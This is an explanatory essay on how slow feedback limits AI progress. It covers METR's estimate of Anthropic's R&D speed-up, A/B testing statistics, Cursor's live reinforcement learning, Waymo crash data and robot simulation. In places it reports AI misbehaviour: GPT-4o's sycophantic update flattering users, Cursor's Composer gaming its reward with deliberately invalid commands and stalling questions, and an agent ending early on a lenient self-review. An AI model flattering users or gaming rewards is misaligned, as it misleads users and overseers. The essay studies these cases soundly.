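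METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was created by the research organisation Epoch AI and combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, some of which it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

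The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic's early scores were too low, its later rise looks larger than it was. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thinks growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast.

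The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, which are the easiest to train on. A laboratory could double its progress on them while improving much more slowly at work that takes months to judge. METR therefore limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks". The index could also understate progress, since METR notes that it has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

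METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and rarely contributes entirely on its own. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

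METR's most relevant finding for the dispute over experimental compute is that it saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. But METR has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found plenty of spare compute, found that small runs predict large ones well, or found no sign of trouble yet.

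Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

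The public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, and there are some reasons to trust it. The team had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it was probably not looking for evidence of one. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Still, the team disagreed internally about how to read the evidence, and nobody outside can redo the analysis.

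METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is higher than the figures Anthropic had published earlier. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI that was still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. The document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

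The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. Shortly before METR published its assessment, the company wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

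### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra argues that to double a laboratory's overall pace, AI must make its researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of the things that make models better.

A laboratory's models improve because it uses more training compute and because better software gets more out of that compute. Suppose each used to supply half of yearly progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires software progress to triple, from half of the old yearly total to one and a half times that total. If software used to supply two thirds, its progress has to rise to 2.5 times the old rate. Cotra puts the required increase at 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

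Better software in turn needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that σ is 1, the middle row of the earlier table. With no extra experimental compute, labour then has to grow by the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labour each month, which raises her estimate to roughly 10 times. She notes that this is close to the 12 times Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are rough, and the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

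Labour may not explain all of this acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become much faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he estimates AI's share of the acceleration at less than half, compared with METR's 80%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because compute for experiments can grow faster while training runs keep growing at the same rate.

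Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With experimental compute unchanged, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour. If experimental compute is also twice what it would otherwise have been (a figure assumed here), tripling progress takes only 4.2 times as much labour. The labour required therefore depends heavily on how fast Anthropic's experimental compute grew, which the company has not made public.

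The two accounts also differ over what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI caused part of the gain that came through the chips. But if much of the gain needed extra chips, a limit on experimental compute would still slow the process, and Tadepalli draws that conclusion for regulation.

METR's estimate also bears on whether labour can replace compute. In the bottom row of the earlier table, no amount of labour can more than double research output while compute stays fixed, so a software speed-up of 2.5 or 3 would require more experimental compute. If AI labour produced most of the speed-up, labour and compute can't be complements as strict as that row assumes. They still could be if Anthropic greatly increased its experimental compute. The public evidence is consistent with both explanations.

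Amdahl's law also limits what faster coding alone can do. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, points out that instant coding would at most double a team's output if half the team's time goes on other work that each piece of code requires. A tenfold gain in labour therefore requires AI to speed up nearly everything researchers do, including deciding what to try.

### Tests of open-ended research

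*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do research with no automated evaluator to guide them, and found that they were bad at deciding what to try. Kirgis and colleagues chose two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and asked each paper's authors to write down their main research questions. An agent then worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for running experiments. Because the papers were not yet public, the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, judged the results.

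*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that reviewers rejected both papers produced by agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agents could do the engineering and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but they lacked the judgement to carry the research through. One persistent fault was that they did not back out of dead ends effectively. The team based this assessment on more than a hundred hours spent reading the agents' logs.

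The agents had resources to spare. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World, and one of them declared its project finished seven hours early, soon after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Without a reliable score, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their several automated reviewers, which had recommended acceptance from the early drafts on. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead ran out of money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving about 100 hours unused.

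Two papers are very little evidence. The authors who judged the work knew that an AI had done it and had their own answers to compare it with, which may have made them stricter. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so a rejection doesn't show that the work was worse than a typical researcher's. How the agents used their time and money is more informative, since it doesn't depend on the reviewers' standards.

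These results are compatible with METR's. At Anthropic, people still choose the questions and notice when a line of work has failed, while AI does much of the work in between. That arrangement can double a laboratory's pace even if the same AI would produce poor papers when left alone for a week. METR also studied newer models and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

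AI does far better when a computer does the scoring. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a 52-fold speed-up on a task in which an AI model rewrites training code to make it run faster. As in autoresearch, each attempt gets a quick automatic score. The size of such a gain depends heavily on how slow the code was at the start. Even a genuine 52-fold gain in one program speeds up only the part of research spent running that program, and it does not help researchers decide which model is worth training.

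## Software tested on live users

An AI laboratory can measure how fast a training program runs without involving users, but a company that changes a shop's checkout page or a chatbot's tone needs to know how people respond. The new code may be ready within minutes, and the company can release it to millions of people immediately. It must then wait until enough people have used the new version to show whether it is better.

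### How an A/B test works

The usual method is a controlled online experiment, or *A/B test*. The company splits users at random into two groups, shows one the existing version (A) and the other the changed version (B), and compares how the groups behave. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, advise running both versions at the same time, so that a holiday or a news event affects both equally. They note that phones and tablets are hard to test this way because these devices take a long time to manufacture and modify.

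Companies run these tests because their staff are bad at predicting the results. Only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. An AI system that proposes changes faster still needs these tests, unless it also predicts how users will respond much better than people do.

Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a designer hopes that a new page will raise this to 5.1%. With 1,000 people in each group, the better page would produce one extra buyer on average, but chance alone typically makes the groups differ by about ten. The test needs far larger groups. If p is the baseline rate and d is the difference to detect, the number of users in each group is about

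n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) explain where the 16 comes from in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*. By convention, a test should detect a difference only 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, and 80% of the time when they really differ by d. To meet both standards, d must be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference between the groups, which is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

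For the shop, 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² comes to 760,000 users per group. If 100,000 new people visit each day, filling both groups takes about 15 days. Because the formula divides by the square of d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users.

| Relative rise in sales | New rate (from 5%) | Users per group | Time at 100,000 new users a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 30,400 | 15 hours |
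| 2% | 5.1% | 760,000 | 15 days |
| 1% | 5.05% | 3.04 million | 61 days |
| 0.3% | 5.015% | 33.8 million | 22 months |

Most real changes belong near the bottom of the table. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical effect at under 1%. The paper checks a published claim, based on a test with only 919 visits, that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements on a web page raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with about two to three million users each, for 42 days on one site and 112 days on the other two. The estimated gains were between 0.16% and 0.73%, all small enough to be due to chance.

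The formula also assumes that every observation is independent. A shop that counts visits instead of people breaks this assumption, because visits by the same person tend to be similar. When Zhou and colleagues allowed for this in one real test, the planned duration rose from one week to four.

Large companies make up for slow tests by running many at once. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. They estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Microsoft runs about 100,000. If each of Microsoft's tests lasted two weeks, about 3,800 would be running on any given day. But the results of one test can't inform the design of another that is already running, and proposing changes faster doesn't give the company more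 users to test them on.

### Waits that more users do not shorten

A site with 100 million visitors a day could fill both of the shop's groups in 22 minutes. Kohavi and Longbotham still recommend running a test for at least one full week, and preferably several, because people behave differently at weekends.

People also need time to get used to a change. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes two ways this distorts a short test. In a *novelty effect*, people try a feature because it is new and then lose interest. In a *primacy effect*, the benefit appears only after people have learned to use the feature. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test of badges at Pinterest that raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% later.

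Effects on retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, take even longer to appear. On social media, according to the same experts, a change in how the site ranks content takes around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily use. Assuming the effect builds up along an exponential curve, only 28% of it is visible after two weeks. A company that can't wait longer than that needs about 13 times as many users as it would need to detect the full effect.

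Sometimes the early result is even the opposite of the long-term one. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These people were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months.

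Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that people publish them more often because they are interesting. The best evidence for this view comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions drawn from the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests there with results measured at day 63. The two agreed about 95% of the time. However, the early data identified only 79% of the changes worth launching in one analysis and 65% in another. Both findings can hold if most changes make no clear difference at either date, because those tests count as agreement.

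A proxy that worked in past tests can also fail once people start optimising for it. One expert imagined a company finding that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but users may not stay any longer. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for well-run long experiments, though even a few help a company check its quick measures.

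### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. The update had done well in automated tests and an A/B test, but it made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

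Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions without live users, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to its testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

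The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the fault and about five to withdraw the release fully. Few industries can recall a product so quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect a very large number of people.

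A longer A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI blamed itself in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, for relying on short-term feedback and overlooking how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that people who tried the update were also more likely to return each day. A longer test that measured daily returns could therefore have made the update look even better. A test for flattery, such as one Anthropic had developed in 2022, would have been more useful and would not have needed live users.

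Other harms took much longer to recognise. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Such cases don't establish how often the chatbot was the cause. A small A/B test would probably miss harms this rare, and tests of self-driving cars have the same problem. In August, about five months after the emails, OpenAI switched the default to GPT-5, a less flattering model.

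Even then, users' preferences were a poor guide to what was good for them. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. When OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported another protest by GPT-4o's remaining users, partly over the newer model's personality.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

Offline tests can also overstate the quality of code, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures by how much. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, and automated tests check whether it fixes the problem. In a real project, a patch must also satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the official code.

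METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and METR did not tell them the source of each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

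Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated tests. Some rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half the time. This was about 50 minutes when the tests were used to judge success and 8 minutes when the maintainers judged it, though these estimates are less stable than the acceptance rates.

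The models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR thinks that better instructions or some feedback could fix many of the faults, and newer models may make fewer of them. But feedback from maintainers adds a delay that the benchmark leaves out, since each revision has to go back to a person who may be busy.

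### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has shortened the wait for feedback from live users to a few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from users' sessions with the current version. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model accordingly, and runs tests to catch any serious decline. It then releases the new version and starts again. One cycle takes about five hours, so about 72 would fit into the 15 days that the shop needed for one A/B test.

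Part of the reason is that programmers react quickly, usually within an hour of seeing a suggested edit. Cursor also doesn't try to prove that each new version is better than the last, since training can make progress as long as its many small steps go in the right direction on average. The shop, by contrast, has to be confident about one page. Cursor then uses an A/B test to measure the accumulated result. For Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

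Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward, in which the model earns 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 points, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

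Even with heavy traffic, Cursor has to train in successive rounds. The training method works properly only on users' reactions to the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new data. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward, much as program searches exploit their evaluators. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits over time and changed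 the reward.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to hide in live use, because people trying to get work done notice when a model fails. That is plausible for a broken command, but less convincing for faults that users enjoy, as OpenAI found with flattery, or faults that appear only later. A programmer may keep an edit today that a maintainer would reject, or that makes the program harder to change next year.

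Live training also hasn't replaced simulated tasks. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. And the live loop may slow as the models improve. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Cursor would learn more from each response, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work, but it would have to wait longer for that response.

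## Self-driving cars and robots

Cursor can learn from its users' reactions within hours, but developers of self-driving cars get far less feedback on how likely a car is to kill someone, because fatal crashes are rare. In the United States, one person dies for roughly every 92 million miles driven, and a car driven 12,000 miles a year would take more than 7,600 years to cover that distance. Robots in homes and factories fail much more often, which gives their developers more feedback, but a physical robot can't practise faster than real time.

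### How many miles show that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The simplest case is a test in which nobody dies.

Let f be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − f)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−fn) when f is tiny. If a car's true death rate is f or worse, its chance of a clean record over n miles is therefore at most e^(−fn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below f, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

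n = −ln(1 − C)/f.

For 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the cars must drive three times the distance in which human drivers would average one death, without a death themselves. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the required distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years.

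One death during the test would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to 578 million. Even cars with a true death rate one-fifth of the human rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Passing this test also shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the difference reliably, which would take the same fleet 518 years. As with the shop's checkout page, smaller differences need far more data. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

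A larger fleet shortens the wait because more cars can log miles at the same time. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The table applies that pace to RAND's distances.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean record needed to match it | Time at Waymo's pace | Miles needed to show a 20% lower rate | Time at Waymo's pace |
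|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 16.5 months | 11 billion | 55 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 1 week | 161 million | 10 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 3 days | 65 million | 4 months |

Less severe crashes give earlier evidence because they happen more often. But they are a good proxy for deaths only if the software's crashes have roughly the same mix of severities as people's. With human drivers, there are about 70 reported injuries for every death. Software that rarely bumped another car but occasionally drove into a road crew at full speed could have a low injury count and still kill more people than human drivers do.

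### Why each software change reopens the question

A self-driving car's safety record describes the version of the software that drove those miles. A new version may fix one fault and introduce another, so a strict tester would restart the mileage count after every update. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 23 million miles. Human drivers at the national rate would average a quarter of a death over that distance, so no version would stay on the road long enough for anyone to learn its death rate.

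Waymo instead pools the miles from all its software versions. It says that dividing them would leave too little data for firm conclusions, and that researchers have long pooled data when studying other safety systems, such as automatic braking. It also points out that recent versions have driven a large share of the miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports the total as of September 2025. By June 2026 it had reached 271 million, so more than half of the miles were driven in those nine months.

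Even so, a pooled record can hide a recent change for the worse. At current rates, Waymo's cars have about 11 crashes a month with a reported injury. If an update doubled that, the company would probably notice within a month or two. But the cars have had only about three crashes involving serious injury or death in the entire record, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for years.

For this reason Waymo can't rely on crash statistics to approve an update. It tests each new version against acceptance criteria before release, and the crash record shows much later whether the approved versions have been safe. A good safety record for one version supports the next mainly by raising confidence in the approval process.

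### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta where its cars operate. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June 2026, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
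| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo has a stake in these results, but outsiders can check them. The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the company publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it counted.

The human side of the comparison is less certain, but not by nearly enough to reverse the result. About a third of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction also varies by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo's injury rates in the two cities are fairly similar, and the gap is mainly because human drivers crash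 much more often in San Francisco.

The comparison also covers a limited kind of driving. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data for including only city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. The five cities get little or no snow, so the record is a poor guide to how the cars will perform in winter in Denver, where Waymo announced in July that it would soon begin driverless operation.

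Waymo's 271 million miles don't establish that its cars cause fewer deaths, even though the total is close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation. RAND's figure applies only to a test with no deaths, and its benchmark covers all American roads and vehicles, including freeways, motorcycles and large trucks. Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category because it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

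### How long it takes to learn that a repair has failed

Waymo can update the software in its whole fleet over the air. Finding out whether an update has solved a problem takes longer, as the company's difficulties on freeways show.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. The company paused its freeway service, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles for a software update, and began returning to freeways on 29 July. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises a later recall filing that lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

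On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway service elsewhere. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the new recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

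The first repair therefore took 72 days to reach the road, and another 64 days passed before the earliest incident in the new filing. Faster programming could have shortened the 72 days, but the 64 days depended on how often the cars encountered closed lanes and how often the repaired software misread them. A better repair would have made failures rarer, so the remaining fault would have taken even longer to find.

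None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury, so Waymo's crash rates would not have revealed the problem. Near misses are more common than crashes and give earlier warning if someone notices and records them.

Other repairs have also been slow. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped for an officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, drove on and hit another car. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed an update to fix the problem, so NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed.

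Regulators can limit the harm from such faults without stopping the whole service. Rules adopted in April 2026 let the California DMV restrict one kind of driving, so Waymo's cars there still carry passengers on ordinary streets but stay off the freeways. Kalra and Paddock had recommended rules of this sort, which regulators revise as evidence comes in, because they expected the cars' safety to remain uncertain even after they went into public use.

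Waymo has kept expanding despite these problems. It now operates in 15 American cities and enters new ones in stages, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo carried people from a waiting list for about six months before opening to everyone in August. It has announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore, and El Español also reports plans for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Roads and habits differ from place to place, so the company has to repeat at least part of the testing in each one.

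*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California, where it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September, carried no passenger. Those miles still test the software, but they could make the injury rate look better because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%.

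### Simulated miles

Most miles on real roads are uneventful, so a self-driving car learns little from them. In a simulator, engineers can choose which situations the car faces, repeat them with small changes, and run many versions at once.

Waymo has used simulation to study fatal crashes, for which road evidence is scarcest. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in control of one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because the study included only crashes that people had caused.

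Engineers also have to build the simulated scenes. A *world model*, an AI model that learns from recordings how scenes change over time, reduces this work by generating new ones. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces matching images and laser measurements for events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The company says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation, many times farther than it has driven on real roads.

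Simulated miles can't simply replace real ones in RAND's formula. The formula assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later, but engineers deliberately fill a simulator with unusual events. They also have few real recordings of the rarest events, so they can't easily check whether the world model simulates them accurately. If simulated road workers always put their cones where the software expects them, engineers will learn little about how the car handles real roadworks, even from a billion simulated miles.

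Developers can also run new software in the background on cars that a person or an older version is driving, and compare its choices with what the car did. This tests the new version in real traffic without putting anyone at risk. But if the new version would have braked earlier, nobody can observe how the driver behind would have reacted, so developers need a simulator to estimate what would have happened next.

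### Robot practice in real time and in simulation

A robot that learns by trial and error gets at most one hour of practice per hour, and usually less, because charging, repairs and returning objects to their starting places also take time.

Measuring progress takes time as well. If a robot succeeds about half the time, estimating its success rate to within 1.4 percentage points takes about 5,000 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, including the reset, one robot would need about a week of nonstop work. A robot meant to work in any home also needs tests in different kitchens, with different objects and lighting. Engineers must repeat many of these tests each time they change the program.

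A simulator removes most of this waiting. It can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, each faster than real time, and reset them instantly. Running 4,096 copies at ten times normal speed produces more than four and a half years of practice every hour. In 2018 OpenAI trained Dactyl, a program that controls a robotic hand, on about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours, roughly 17,500 times faster than a single physical hand could have practised.

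### The sim-to-real gap

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a robot trained in a simulator operates in the real world. Much of it comes from inaccurate simulation of contact between objects. A simulator calculates motion in small steps, but the forces between two hard objects change abruptly when they touch, slip or stick, so a small error in one step can greatly change where an object ends up.

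An error in simulated friction can be enough to make a learned skill fail on a real robot. Suppose a robot learns to carry a cup on a tray, and tilting the tray lets it move faster. The cup starts to slide when the tangent of the tilt angle exceeds the friction coefficient, which measures how well the two surfaces grip. If the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.5, the robot can tilt the tray almost 27 degrees. If the real coefficient is 0.4 because the tray is slightly greasy, the cup slides at about 22 degrees. A robot that learned to tilt the tray 25 degrees would succeed every time in the simulator and drop the cup in reality.

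Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A few numbers give the position of a cup, but a towel can fold in countless ways, and each fold changes how the rest hangs. A simulator has to divide the towel into many small pieces and calculate how they pull on one another, which is slow and only approximate. Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. Images from real cameras have glare and blur, and they arrive with a slight delay that the simulator may leave out.

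Training can widen the gap between simulation and reality. A robot that practises for 100 simulated years can find movements that work only because the simulator models some force incorrectly, just as Sakana's program search found a flaw in its evaluation code.

One remedy is to measure the real robot and its surroundings more carefully and correct the simulator to match. This works well for a known machine in a factory, but less well for robots in restaurants, because engineers can't measure every tray in every restaurant.

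Another is *domain randomisation*, in which engineers vary the simulator's settings during training so that the real conditions are likely to fall within the range. If the friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.7, a robot that must succeed every time learns to keep the tray below about 17 degrees. It carries the cup safely on the greasy tray, but more slowly than necessary. A robot that can remember its last few movements may do better, because it can detect the cup starting to slip and adjust.

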